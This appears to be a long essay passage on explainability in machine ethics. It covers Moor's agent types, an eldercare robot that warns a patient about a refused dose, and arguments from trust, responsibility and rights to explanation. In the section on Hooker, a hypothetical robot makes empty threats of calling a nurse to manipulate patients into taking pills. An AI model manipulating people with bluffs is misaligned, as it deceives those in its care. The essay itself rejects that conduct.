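# Explainability as a requirement for ethical autonomous systems

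## Machine ethics, explanation and trust

An autonomous system is a machine or program, such as a care robot or a driverless car, that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Some of these actions matter morally because they help people, harm them or override what they want. Designers have to get the behaviour right, but many researchers hold that the system should also be able to give its reasons, an ability they call explainability. The words "explain", "reason" and "trust" need some care here because each has more than one meaning.

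### A robot and a refused dose

Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, describe a robot that assists an elderly person and has six possible actions. It can charge its battery. It can remind the patient that a medication is due and bring it to her. If she has not moved for some time, it can engage her by trying to get a response. It can warn her that it will notify an overseer, such as a nurse, if she refuses the medication or does not respond. It can notify the overseer, which it is meant to do when a warning has not worked. When nothing needs doing, it returns to a position where it looks for another task.

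Suppose the patient's medication is due, the robot has reminded her, and she has refused to take it. The robot's battery is full, and it has not yet warned her. In the implementation that Liao and colleagues describe, the robot warns her next. Looking for another task would leave her at risk from the missed dose, and notifying the overseer would deal with that risk but bypass her.

The robot is a value-driven agent, which means it picks its next action by an ethical preference over actions. Software by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson learned this preference from cases that ethicists had judged. The robot scores each action by how far it satisfies or violates a list of duties, which are morally relevant aims such as minimizing harm to the patient, and then ranks the actions.

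### Machine ethics and Moor's classification

Machine ethics is the study of how to constrain or equip machines so that they act in morally acceptable ways. Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, distinguish it from the larger field of AI ethics or robot ethics, which concerns how the people who develop, make and operate these machines should behave. Machine ethics covers whether the robot should go to the overseer after the patient's first refusal, while AI ethics covers whether the manufacturer may sell a log of those refusals.

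"Constrain or equip" hides a real choice. An engineer could simply delete the unacceptable actions from the robot's repertoire, and the robot would then behave acceptably with no trace of an ethical consideration inside it. Or the engineer could give it something like a principle, a rule saying which actions are permitted or preferred, and leave it to work out what the rule implies. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, proposed a classification in 2006 that marks this difference, and most later writers start from it. In a restatement a year later, Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguished four kinds of agent:

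- *Ethical impact agents* are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Even a computerized watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- *Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are cash machines, which must give out the right amount, and the devices that alert pilots when a plane is close to the ground.
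- *Explicit ethical agents* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, decide what to do, and work out a resolution when principles conflict.
- *Full ethical agents* make ethical judgements too, and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard case.

A care robot with the fixed instruction "after a refusal, call the nurse" would be an implicit ethical agent. The value-driven robot looks like an explicit one, since it compares its options by the duties at stake. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor described explicit agents as "acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics". He recommended them as the target for research because full agents might never exist and implicit ones would be too modest a goal. In 2007 he still called an explicit ethical robot futuristic.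 Winfield and colleagues later counted five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots. They thought these were arguably explicit agents, though all five had very limited ethics and ran in constrained laboratory settings. One of the five was the Andersons' GenEth, the program that helps ethicists turn their judgements on cases into a principle.

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) interprets Moor's classification as requiring explicit ethical agents to be able to justify their choices, whereas Winfield and colleagues treat that ability as a feature of full ethical agents. When Moor (2007) defines the classes, he mentions justification only for full agents, who can provide it "in many cases". But he makes it central to judging how good an explicit agent is. One could compare the robot's decisions with human judgements of the same situations,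 but people disagree about ethics, so a mismatch with one human verdict proves little. Moor therefore thought it more convincing to ask the robot for its justifications and assess those. On this reading, a robot that cannot justify its choices might still be an explicit ethical agent, but its owners would lack the best evidence that it is competent. The 2007 text supports this weaker requirement better than the one Dennis and Fisher attribute to Moor.

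Moor added that a robot may be perfectly competent to decide what a woman should have for her next meal, and she may still, with good reason, want to decide for herself. This limit matters when a patient refuses her medication, because a robot's good justifications establish its competence but not its right to make the decision.

Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, object that Moor distinguishes implicit from explicit agents by how a machine reasons internally, which is hard to examine in complex and opaque systems. They would instead draw the line from the outside, using two conditions. The first is that an observer has a theory of which actions count as ethical that partly predicts what the machine does, and predicts it better than any rival theory. The second is that nobody can guarantee that the machine will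 always choose one of those actions. If someone can, they argue, the machine is a product with a safety feature, and a failure is a defect, as with a toaster that electrocutes its user.

The eldercare robot may well fail this test. It represents the world as ten yes-or-no facts, so there are at most 1,024 combinations, and an engineer could list the action it would choose in each. If the robot's perceptions are taken as given, such a list comes close to a guarantee, and Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would then call the robot implicit. They classify any machine that merely receives a table of numbers and calculates the best option the same way. For explainability, though, this label matters less than what the robot represents. It has representations of harm to the patient and of respect for her autonomy, and an explanation can cite these. The robot with the fixed instruction has no such representations,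 so anyone who wants its reasons has to ask the programmer.

### Explanations, justifications and reasons

An explanation is an account of why a system acted as it did, while a justification appeals to norms or values to argue that the action was right or permissible. Suppose a robot warns a patient who has refused her medication. The explanation is that the robot registered a refusal and ranked a warning above its other options. The justification is that a missed dose could harm her and a warning intrudes on her less than a call to the overseer. An action can have an explanation without being justified. If a faulty sensor registers a refusal when the patient has swallowed the pill, the false reading explains the warning but doesn't justify it.

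Liao and colleagues, unlike some others, treat justification as one type of explanation, alongside the trace (a record of the steps that led to the output) and the strategy (the general approach behind those steps). They chose to work on justification partly because an earlier empirical study had found it the most effective type for changing users' attitudes toward a system. That finding is about persuasion and doesn't show whether the attitudes changed in the right direction.

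Philosophers of action distinguish normative reasons, which are facts that count for or against an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations the agent acted on. If a robot warns a patient about a missed dose, the possible harm to her is a normative reason for the warning, even if the robot's program does not represent harm. It is the robot's motivating reason only if harm to her figured in the ranking that produced the warning. A speech module could cite the harm even when the choice depended on something else, such as the state of the battery. That explanation would be unfaithful, even if it was ethically sound, because a faithful explanation cites the considerations that produced the decision.

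Moor addressed whether a robot can have a motivating reason by borrowing the idea of the intentional stance from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking this stance means predicting and explaining a complex system by treating it as if it had beliefs, desires and goals. People already do this when they say that a word processor changed a spelling because it "believed" another one was correct. Moor thought such talk was useful and often accurate, because it roughly follows the flow of information in the machine, and he did not think it committed anyone to the view that machines believe things as people do. So "the robot warned her in order to prevent harm" can be true in a modest sense, provided that the robot used information about harm in making the choice.

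### Transparency and trust

People often use "transparency" and "explainability" interchangeably. Robbins, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, observed in 2019 that Microsoft, Google, the World Economic Forum and the European Union's draft guidelines all included a principle of this kind, variously worded as "transparency", "explainability" or "understandability". Dennis and Fisher also use a single heading, "explainability or scrutability", to cover inspecting design documents that set out the robot's ethical rules, extracting an explanation from the robot after a decision, and reconstructing a decision after something has gone wrong, using a recorder they call an ethical black box.

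A system is transparent to the extent that someone with access and training can examine it and find out how it works. It is explainable to the extent that it, or a tool attached to it, can account for a particular decision in terms the person asking can follow. Giving the patient's family the robot's complete principle would make the robot transparent, but it would not tell the patient why the robot is threatening to call someone.

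Two descriptions of the Andersons' work from the same year differ on whether the systems could explain their decisions. Dennis and Fisher wrote that GenEth can, because it can state how two options compared on each ethical feature and point to the principle. Liao and colleagues wrote that the existing value-driven agent "cannot provide explanations about why an action is taken", because the relevant knowledge was informal and partly implicit. Both descriptions can be fair. The comparisons could be inspected, which is a kind of transparency, but by Liao and colleagues' account the agent had no formal means of using its knowledge to produce an explanation.

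Trust is a person's attitude toward a system, while trustworthiness consists of the properties that make relying on the system warranted, whether or not anyone does. A patient may trust a robot because its voice is kind, even though its sensor misreads one refusal in ten. Researchers who study reliance on machines aim for calibrated trust, in which people rely heavily on a system where it is right and little where it is wrong. This patient would then doubt the robot when it reports a refusal and rely on it for the rest.

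In a talk recorded in Fisher, List and colleagues' *Ethics and Trust*, Bertram Malle of Brown University distinguishes capacity trust, the perception that an agent is capable and reliable, from moral trust, the perception that it is sincere and ethical. A year of punctual reminders gives the patient grounds for capacity trust, but little evidence of whether the robot would respect a considered refusal. To judge that, she would want to know which considerations the robot takes into account. At the same meeting, Andreas Matthias of Lingnan University argued that certification can produce trust in a process but not trust that a robot shares its user's values. He doubted that the technology industry in its present economic form could produce trust in shared values at all.

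### How the two fields met

That meeting took place in April 2019 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars. It followed a 2016 seminar there, "Engineering Moral Agents", which ended with a call to extend the discussion from ethics to trust and ways to check whether a machine deserves it. The 35 participants in 2019 came from fields including AI, philosophy, robotics, logic, linguistics and political science, so the organisers gave most of the first day to tutorials to help them follow one another. They disagreed about whether machines can make moral decisions. Raja Chatila of Sorbonne University said that such systems cannot, because ethical discernment is not merely a computational process, but he named explainability among their most important features. Thomas Powers of the University of Delaware argued that a machine following accepted moral rules does make moral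 decisions and needs no consciousness to do so. People can evidently want explanations from these machines without settling whether the machines are moral agents.

The explicit case for joining the two fields came between the seminars, at a conference in Florida in January 2018. In *From Machine Ethics to Machine Explainability and Back*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2018) used a toy example with medical care robots to argue that justified trust requires a system to be able to explain its decisions, even if someone has verified that it behaves morally. They also argued that the explanations have to refer to the moral reasoning the system actually carried out, so an explanation component cannot be an independent add-on. They developed the proposal in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019), and Speith took it further in a doctoral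 thesis at Saarland University in 2023.

The Andersons came to explanation from machine ethics. Their project site, Machine Ethics, lists a medical program, MedEthEx, for 2006 and GenEth for 2012 to 2014, but explanation appears as a separate project only from 2018, the year of their paper with Beishui Liao of Zhejiang University. Liao and colleagues describe ethical and explainable AI as an area shared by computer science, philosophy, logic and the social sciences. In their own method, ethicists supply the judgements, machine learning supplies the principle, and logic supplies the form of the explanation. Both they and Baum's group use formal argumentation, which represents considerations as arguments that can attack and defeat one another. In the eldercare robot, the argument for warning the patient defeats the argument for notifying the overseer, and an explanation can include that defeat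 and the part of the principle that decided it.

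## Deciding whether the system owes an explanation, and why

A manufacturer that promises explanations from its care robot has to store a record of each decision, and may have to give up a more accurate method because nobody can follow how it works. Patients and nurses have to spend time on the explanations. Because of these burdens, a requirement to explain needs to be justified. The arguments in the literature are based on trust, responsibility, the position of people under an institution's power, and the nature of ethical action. They support different requirements, and some support less than intended.

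### Trust in a system that lacks information

Laid out in steps, the argument from trust that Baum and colleagues make comes to roughly this:

1. A system that acts in the world often lacks facts on which the right action depends.
2. It will therefore sometimes act badly, even if its moral constraints are correct.
3. People who see only its behaviour cannot tell these mistakes from the results of bad constraints.
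4. Justified trust requires some way to tell them apart.
5. So the system has to be able to explain its decisions.

One example is a hospital robot that looks after up to three patients in separate rooms and has a limited battery. It can either answer a request or go and recharge. A request may be for a glass of water or for resuscitation, but the robot isn't told which, because patients who could mark their own requests as urgent would be tempted to do so every time. The moral rule is simple. The robot should answer every urgent request, and recharge if the request is minor and the battery would not last the trip there and back. But applying the rule depends on how urgent the request is, which the robot can only estimate from probabilities.

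Suppose the robot's battery is low, it estimates a 2% chance of an emergency, and it leaves to recharge while a patient's heart has stopped. A nurse who sees it leave cannot tell from its behaviour alone whether it followed a sound rule and was unlucky or simply maximises expected utility. Baum and colleagues point out that a robot of the second kind could abandon a patient who needs resuscitation now to save power for several resuscitations it expects later. The nurse should respond very differently in the two cases.

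The steps about telling the cases apart are a reconstruction. Baum and colleagues mostly argue directly from bad outcomes to a lack of trust, though they mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, where outsiders needed to distinguish deliberate misconduct from malfunction. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) asserts the same conclusion but adds little argument for it.

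The nurse could also judge the robot by counting how many emergencies it reaches in time. If it reaches more than the staff did before it arrived, it is hard to see why she also needs its reasons. The philosopher Alex John London makes this objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Medicine accepts treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and evidence that it worked justified its use. Plausible reasons can even mislead. Drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats seemed certain to save heart attack survivors, until a trial in the late 1980s found that more patients died on them than on a placebo.

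This objection succeeds against the argument as stated. A long record under realistic conditions warrants trust, even in a system that sometimes makes mistakes, because the record already includes the mistakes. The nurse doesn't need to know which failures came from ignorance and which from a bad rule if both kinds are rare enough. But she still has no way to predict how the robot will do when conditions change, such as on a ward with sicker patients, or to get it repaired. Speith (2024) writes in *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability* that explanation can help with repair, because after an unacceptable outcome it can help people find where a machine's moral capacities are defective. In the hospital case, it would show whether the engineers should revise the 2% estimate or the rule.

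### Reliability where people disagree about the right action

London's comparison assumes that people agree on what counts as a good outcome, which is not always true of the robot's decisions. Doctor and patient agree that less pain is better, so a trial can measure whether a treatment works. Nobody can run the same kind of trial on whether a robot should call the nurse when a competent woman refuses her medication. If she takes the pill after the call, her children may disagree about whether the call was a success, since she had said no.

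An engineer could measure agreement with ethicists instead. Suppose a panel judges 100 cases and is unanimous on 90. On the other 10, half the panel would call the nurse and half would respect the refusal. Robots A and B both get the 90 right, but in the disputed cases A always calls the nurse and B never does. Each robot agrees with the average panel member in 95 of the 100 cases. A patient choosing between them would most want to know how they treat contested refusals, and their identical scores don't show that difference.

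Reliability cannot replace reasons here, because people share no standard for judging whether the robot is reliable. Moor's proposal to assess a robot's justifications because human verdicts conflict fits these cases best. Still, the example does not justify requiring a full explanation of every decision, since one sentence on the box would be enough to tell A from B. The patient needs an explanation of a particular decision only for what that sentence leaves out, such as whether the robot interpreted her refusal as a considered choice or as confusion. Knowing which side a robot takes also does not establish whether that side is right.

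### A person who must answer for the decision

Sometimes the robot passes a decision on. When it notifies the overseer, a nurse has to decide whether to visit, telephone or leave the patient alone, and she will have to answer for what she does. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, build an argument on this position:

1. When the stakes are high, there should be someone who can fittingly take the blame for a wrong decision.
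2. Often that can only be a person who makes the particular decision with the system's advice.
3. She is responsible for a wrong only if she is in a position to know that she is committing it.
4. Without an explanation of the advice, she often is not.
5. So the system has to give her one, preferably in the form of its reasons.

In their example, Herbert, a human-resources manager, uses an accredited program to rank job applicants. The program recommends excluding April because she is a Black woman, and Herbert, who has good reason to think the program is unbiased, follows the recommendation. Philosophers say that a person is responsible for an action "under a description". If a woman flips a light switch and electrocutes her neighbour because of a fault she could not have foreseen, she is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, Herbert knows that he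 is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. If the program had listed her college, hobbies and zip code as the basis for its recommendation, he might have noticed that the college was historically Black and become suspicious.

Baum and colleagues give two reasons for wanting someone to blame. The first is that people who may face blame take more care. The second is that April, whom the system harmed, has a complaint that justice should recognise. They compare her with Berta, who was harmed by a natural disaster and has nobody to resent. Because people built, bought and used the system that harmed April, it seems wrong to leave her with nobody to resent either. One could blame the developers or the buyers instead, but a harmful output may come from an unusual combination of features that none of them could have foreseen. The developers may even have built the fairest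 system possible, in which case they have done nothing wrong.

Herbert is worse off when he disagrees with the program. Suppose he puts April among his top three because of her grades, languages and work abroad, but the program leaves her off its list. The program may be biased, or it may have detected that applicants with just this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, which would turn Herbert's reasons for hiring her into a reason against. He cannot tell which, so whatever he does is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues see a dilemma for any unexplained recommendation, which is pointless when it matches the person's judgment and undermines their grasp of their own decision when it does not.

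"Arbitrary" is the weak spot. Herbert could compare the program's track record with his own, and Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that this sometimes helps. They reply that the two records may be equally good, and that for a task like finding the best applicant it is hard to establish a record at all. Their own argument offers a better reply. Even if the program has a superb record, so that deferring to it is perfectly sensible, Herbert still does not know that this rejection is one of its rare discriminatory ones. A track record can make his choice reasonable without putting him in a position to answer for it. (Agreement isn't quite pointless either, since a second opinion that matches one's own is grounds for more confidence.)

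In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini (2023) go further and connect explanation to a duty. On their Kantian view, a loan applicant can demand fair treatment from a bank employee because both accept that the demand would hold if they swapped places, and this relationship requires them to share reasons with each other. A machine cannot swap places with the applicant, so the employee has to supply the reasons. If he can only say that "the AI said so", they argue, he is acting as the system's instrument. That seems too strong, since someone who takes a pill on a pharmacist's word is not the pharmacist's instrument if they have grounds to think the pharmacist competent. But the applicant asked what counted against her, and showing that the AI is competent would not answer that question.

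The argument from responsibility is awkward to apply to an autonomous system because it requires a person who decides, and nobody approves the robot's warning before the robot gives it. Baum and colleagues accept this, and recommend that people keep the final say in many high-stakes decisions. They allow exceptions where the stakes are very low, as with film recommendations, or where there is no time to hand over, as in a road emergency in a car that drives better than people do. A warning about a missed pill fits neither exception neatly. The argument clearly supports giving the nurse the robot's reasons along with its alert, for example that the patient refused twice and that this drug is dangerous to miss. It supports much less for the warning itself, perhaps only a record that would help people find out afterwards whether someone was at fault.

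### People who need to object and adapt

Unlike the nurse, the patient makes no decisions on the robot's advice, and the robot has some power over her. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues from positions like the patient's. Vredenburgh begins with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is executed without ever learning the charge, and with schoolteachers in Washington, D.C. The city introduced a model in 2009 to score its teachers and used the scores to help decide whom to dismiss, and teachers could find nobody to explain the results.

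Josef K. and the teachers lacked what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. This is a cluster of abilities: to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers, to adapt one's behaviour to their rules, and to hold them to account for mistakes and unfairness. She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do, one that protects a weighty interest and that nobody could reasonably reject because of its cost. Her argument then runs:

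1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when an institution has authority over them and they cannot reasonably avoid it.
2. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

The claim that explanations do better than other information needs the most defence, since evidence of wrongdoing might seem to be enough. Vredenburgh tests it on the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none, although he was qualified. The applications included personality tests. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint.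 Behm never received an explanation, but the evidence was enough for a complaint. Vredenburgh then asks what would have happened to applicants like Behm whose fathers are not lawyers. Most people who learn that a test or a credit score counted against them do not know why the employer thought it relevant, so they cannot tell whether the employer was wrong.

The other difficulty is cost. A short explanation may leave out what matters, only an expert can use a detailed one, and tailoring explanations to each person would be very expensive. Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe people only a high-level description of their rules and free help from experts in using it. To object, people need the relevant rule and the main reasons for it or for applying it. To adapt, they need the rule and some general facts about what people can do to satisfy it. She points to an Australian program that looked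 for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. It sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work, who had earned nothing in the weeks when they claimed. Anyone who knows the general method can see the flaw without a record of how the program handled a particular claim.

Vredenburgh's requirement is therefore quite different from the one Herbert's case supports. Herbert needs to know the considerations the program acted on in April's case. Vredenburgh argues that people can usually hold decision-makers to account without knowing their motivating reasons. It would help the patient a great deal to be told plainly that the robot warns her after a refusal, calls the nurse if the warning fails, and does so because a missed dose could harm her. She could then argue against the rule, or avoid the call by taking the pill after the warning. Whether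 she has a right to this statement depends on her circumstances. If a public service supplies the robot and she could not live at home without it, she resembles the people in Vredenburgh's examples. If she bought it herself and can switch it off, her claim is weaker. Vredenburgh leaves the exact scope of the right open.

Other philosophers apply similar reasoning to public power. Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, which opaque systems may make impossible. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) base rights to explanation in courtrooms on the value of being able to contest a decision. A robot in a private home doesn't govern anyone, so neither argument applies to it easily.

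Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases there is no such right. They consider three possible rights: one to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, one based on public reason (the idea that those who hold political power must justify its use in terms that citizens can reasonably accept), and one to a higher-level explanation of a whole system of automated decisions. They say each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They also see no justification for demanding more of automated decisions than of other decisions in similar areas of policy. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to justify a right.

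Rarity matters less than it seems to, because the people affected, like the other Kyles, cannot tell in advance whether theirs is one of the rare cases. An auditor can help when thousands of people pass through one system and unfairness shows up in the figures, so Karlan and Kugelberg's view is most plausible for mass screening of applicants or claimants. A single patient's dispute with her robot about one day's events leaves no such statistical pattern.

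Elanor Taylor, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, objects for a different reason. She argues that asking for the reasons behind a decision treats its source as a rational being, which an automated system is not. She compares the request to asking a cloud why it rained on her, and would rather evaluate automated decisions by their outcomes. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues disagree in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, arguing that it can be appropriate to explain a system's outputs by the system's own practical reasons. The argument about Herbert requires only a weaker claim, because in that argument a program's motivating reasons are just the information that played a certain role in producing the output.

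The dispute hardly matters for Vredenburgh's right to explanation, because a patient who wants to know why the robot called the nurse can ask the care service, and the people who run it do have reasons for their rules. Considering outcomes brings us back to the example of the two robots that both score 95.

### Judging a machine by its reasons

Taylor's objection does more damage to an argument that ties explanation to ethics itself. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, defends a view on which a machine's reasons are part of what makes its conduct ethical or unethical:

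1. Behaviour counts as an action only if someone can reasonably explain it by the agent's reasons, as well as by its physical causes.
2. Whether an action is ethical depends on those reasons.
3. So nobody can judge a machine's action ethical without discerning its reasons.

A mosquito's bite is not an action because it has only a chemical and biological explanation. A hiccup is not an action either, but holding one's breath to stop the hiccups is. Hooker imagines a household robot that has not washed the dishes. When its owner asks why, it replies that its joints are starting to rust and that its mechanic advised it to avoid water. Hooker thinks that if the robot can routinely answer like this, the owner may reasonably regard it as an agent, even if she understands its program well enough to predict everything it does.

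On Hooker's account, reasons matter to ethics because of the generalization principle. An agent must be able to believe rationally that its reasons are consistent with everyone who has the same reasons acting the same way. Lying for convenience fails this test because if everyone did it, nobody would believe the lies. Suppose two robots each warn a patient that they will notify the nurse if he misses a dose. The first gives the warning because a missed dose could harm him and it intends to call. The second has no routine for calling anyone and gives the warning only because threats are a convenient way to get patients to take their pills. The patient can't tell the two warnings apart until he refuses a dose. But the second robot's reason fails the test, because if all robots made empty threats whenever it was convenient, patients would ignore them.

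Many philosophers reject the claim that right action depends on the agent's reasons. John Stuart Mill held that someone who saves a drowning person does what is right, whether he acts from duty or hopes for a reward. On Mill's view, the robot was right to warn the patient if warning her was best, whatever its reasons. Hooker's argument has no force against someone who accepts this view. But a weaker conclusion holds on either view, which is that an agent's reasons are evidence of how it will act in situations nobody has observed yet. The rescuer who wants a reward may walk past a drowning person who is too poor to pay one, and the bluffing robot will do nothing when a patient refuses a dose she urgently needs.

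Hooker does not ask for complete transparency. He notes that people are often inscrutable, yet others learn to read their motives well enough. This bears on the double standard that Zerilli and colleagues suspect in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), a complaint that applies to all the arguments so far. Nobody can inspect a nurse's brain, and her account of why she overrode a refusal may be sincere but wrong. People accept it anyway, so it seems unfair to demand a complete account from a machine.

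The complaint is a good one against a demand to know what every part of a neural network contributed to a decision, but it has much less force against a request for reasons, because people ask each other for reasons all the time. Baum and colleagues ask of a program roughly what they would ask of a human expert, and add that a good answer usually mentions only one or a few of the considerations that played a part. Vredenburgh's argument applies to any opaque bureaucracy, whether or not it uses a computer. But she says that requirements on algorithms should be at least as strict as those on people, partly because she thinks computer scientists can now produce explanations with few resources. That may be optimistic for very complex models, since a simple summary can match a model's outputs without showing what produced them.

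There are also reasons to treat a robot somewhat differently from a nurse. A colleague can question the nurse further, and her patients can guess much of what she leaves out because they share a background with her. Other nurses mostly don't repeat her errors of judgement, whereas a robot's program may make the same error in ten thousand homes. These differences justify asking more of the manufacturer before it sells the robot, but they are a weaker reason to require the robot to give each patient a fuller explanation than a person would.

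### Matching the explanation to its purpose

Robbins thinks the need for an explanation depends on what a decision does to people, and that the usual principle of explicability wrongly ties it to the kind of system that made the decision. Robbins's view seems right, and it narrows the requirement considerably. The eldercare robot may owe an explanation when it warns the patient or reports her, but it owes none when it goes to charge its battery while she sleeps.

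Robbins also argues that people can judge whether the reasons in an explanation are acceptable only if they already know which considerations ought to count. But if they know that, they could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. This is a real problem for a system that finds its own patterns in data. The Andersons' agent largely avoids it, because people name the duties and the software learns only how to trade them off. A person can know that harm and autonomy matter without being able to say in general how much of one outweighs how much of the other. Robbins's objection is therefore an argument for building agents this way when their decisions will need explaining.

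In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan opposes treating interpretability as a goal in itself. People want it as a means to other goals, which they can sometimes achieve without it. The arguments above support her view, since each requires an explanation with different contents, and for some of them a substitute is enough.

Writers on regulation draw similar distinctions. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren note in *Lost in Translation* that giving reasons serves due process and acknowledges human agency for the person a decision concerns, and has other functions for the person who makes it. The ICO, the British data-protection regulator, lists six types of explanation in *What goes into an explanation?* Only one, the rationale, gives the reasons for a decision, while others cover such things as the data that went into it and whom to contact for a human review.

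Someone who has to specify an explanation can therefore start from its purpose. The table separates objecting to a decision from adapting to a rule because, under Vredenburgh's argument, the two purposes require explanations with different contents.

| Purpose | What the explanation must contain | Example: the refused dose | What might do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | The considerations that decided the choice, how the system ranks them, and which facts it was unsure of | The robot put possible harm above the patient's wish to be left alone, and it was fairly sure that she had refused | A long record under realistic conditions, if people agree on what counts as a correct action |
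| Responsibility | The system's motivating reasons, in time for the decision, in a form that the decision-maker can compare with her own | The nurse learns with the alert that the patient refused twice and that the drug is dangerous to miss | A better track record can justify deferring to the system, but does not show the nurse what is wrong in this case |
| Contestation | The rule, the main reasons for it, and why it applied to this case | The robot calls the nurse when a warning fails, because a missed dose could cause harm, and it registered no pill taken | Audits, where unfairness shows up across many decisions |
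| Adapting to the rules | The rule, and what people can generally do to get a different result | Taking the pill after the warning prevents the call | Clear instructions before the robot arrives |
| Debugging | The path from the input to the action, in enough detail to locate the fault | A sensor missed the swallowed pill, or the sensor was right and the ranking of duties was wrong | Tests can reveal that a fault exists, but often not where it lies |

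## Stating what must be explained, to whom and when

A manufacturer may know why it should provide explanations, but its engineers need a more specific requirement that they can build to and test. Even the instruction "the robot shall explain its warnings" does not specify whether the patient hears one sentence or receives a printout, or whether she gets it before or after the nurse arrives. Philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists have each worked out what an explanation should contain, but they mean different things by the word. Anyone who draws on all three fields has to decide how to handle their disagreements.

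### Laws and reasons

The modern philosophical debate begins with the deductive-nomological model, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, and the philosopher Carl Hempel gave that model its most influential form. In this model an explanation is an argument. Its premises are at least one general law and some particular facts, and together they entail the event. An explanation of the robot's warning might run like this:

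- Whenever a dose is due, the patient has refused it, the battery is full and the robot has not yet warned her, it warns her.
- All of these conditions held at 9:05.
- Therefore the robot warned her at 9:05.

A strict follower of Hempel would object that a regularity in one model of robot is not a law, and would want the explanation to rest on something more general, such as the physics of the processor.

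Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* distinguishes two further basic types of explanation. An inductive-statistical explanation uses a statistical law to show that the event was highly probable. If the camera recognises 90% of refusals, and the robot warns after every refusal it recognises, the patient's refusal made a warning 90% probable. A deductive-statistical explanation derives one statistical regularity from others. It could explain why robots of this model warn after 90% of refusals, but not why a robot gave a particular warning.

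An engineer can use such arguments to predict the robot's behaviour, but they have well-known weaknesses as explanations. If the robot warns only after a refusal, one can deduce from the warning that the patient refused, but the warning doesn't explain her refusal. Critics of Hempel made the same point about a flagpole, whose height one can calculate from the length of its shadow. The statistical type also fails to explain the errors an investigator most needs to understand. When the robot misses a refusal, the premises made that outcome improbable, so they cannot explain it until someone finds a further fact, such as sunlight on the camera. The deduction about 9:05 is equally valid for a robot with a fixed instruction to warn and for one that weighs harm against autonomy, so it shows that the warning was to be expected but doesn't give the reasons in favour of it.

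Donald Davidson gave a different account in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). He held that people explain an action by giving the agent's reason for it, which he called rationalization, without implying an excuse. The explanation cites a belief paired with a desire or some other favourable attitude, a pair that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes as a "primary reason". For example, a woman flips a switch because she wants light and believes that flipping it will produce light. Similarly, the robot warned the patient because it gives weight to preventing harm and its information implied that a warning would help.

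When Davidson wrote, many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits him with demolishing that consensus. He argued that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without performing it for that reason. The robot, for example, might have a second routine that makes it speak to the patient whenever she has been silent for an hour. At 9:05 the missed dose and her silence would both be reasons to speak to her, but only the missed dose triggered the warning. Both reasons fit the action equally well, so fit alone cannot show which one produced it. Davidson thought that only a causal connection could. This gives a philosophical basis for demanding that explanations be faithful as well as sensible. He also thought that someone can cite a cause without knowing the law that connects it to the effect, so the answer given to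 the patient need not include Hempel's premises.

A consideration can cause an action without being the reason for it. In a later paper, Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused this, but he did not let go for that reason. Similarly, calculating the possible harm could crash a robot's program, and the restart could play a stored warning. A specification should therefore ask for the considerations that led to the action through the robot's ranking of its options, and exclude those that caused it in some other way.

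### How people explain behaviour

Even so, many correct explanations of the warning remain, and which of them people want is an empirical question. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions to answer it, although the experts who understand a system best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. He surveyed more than 250 social science publications and reported four main findings about everyday explanation.

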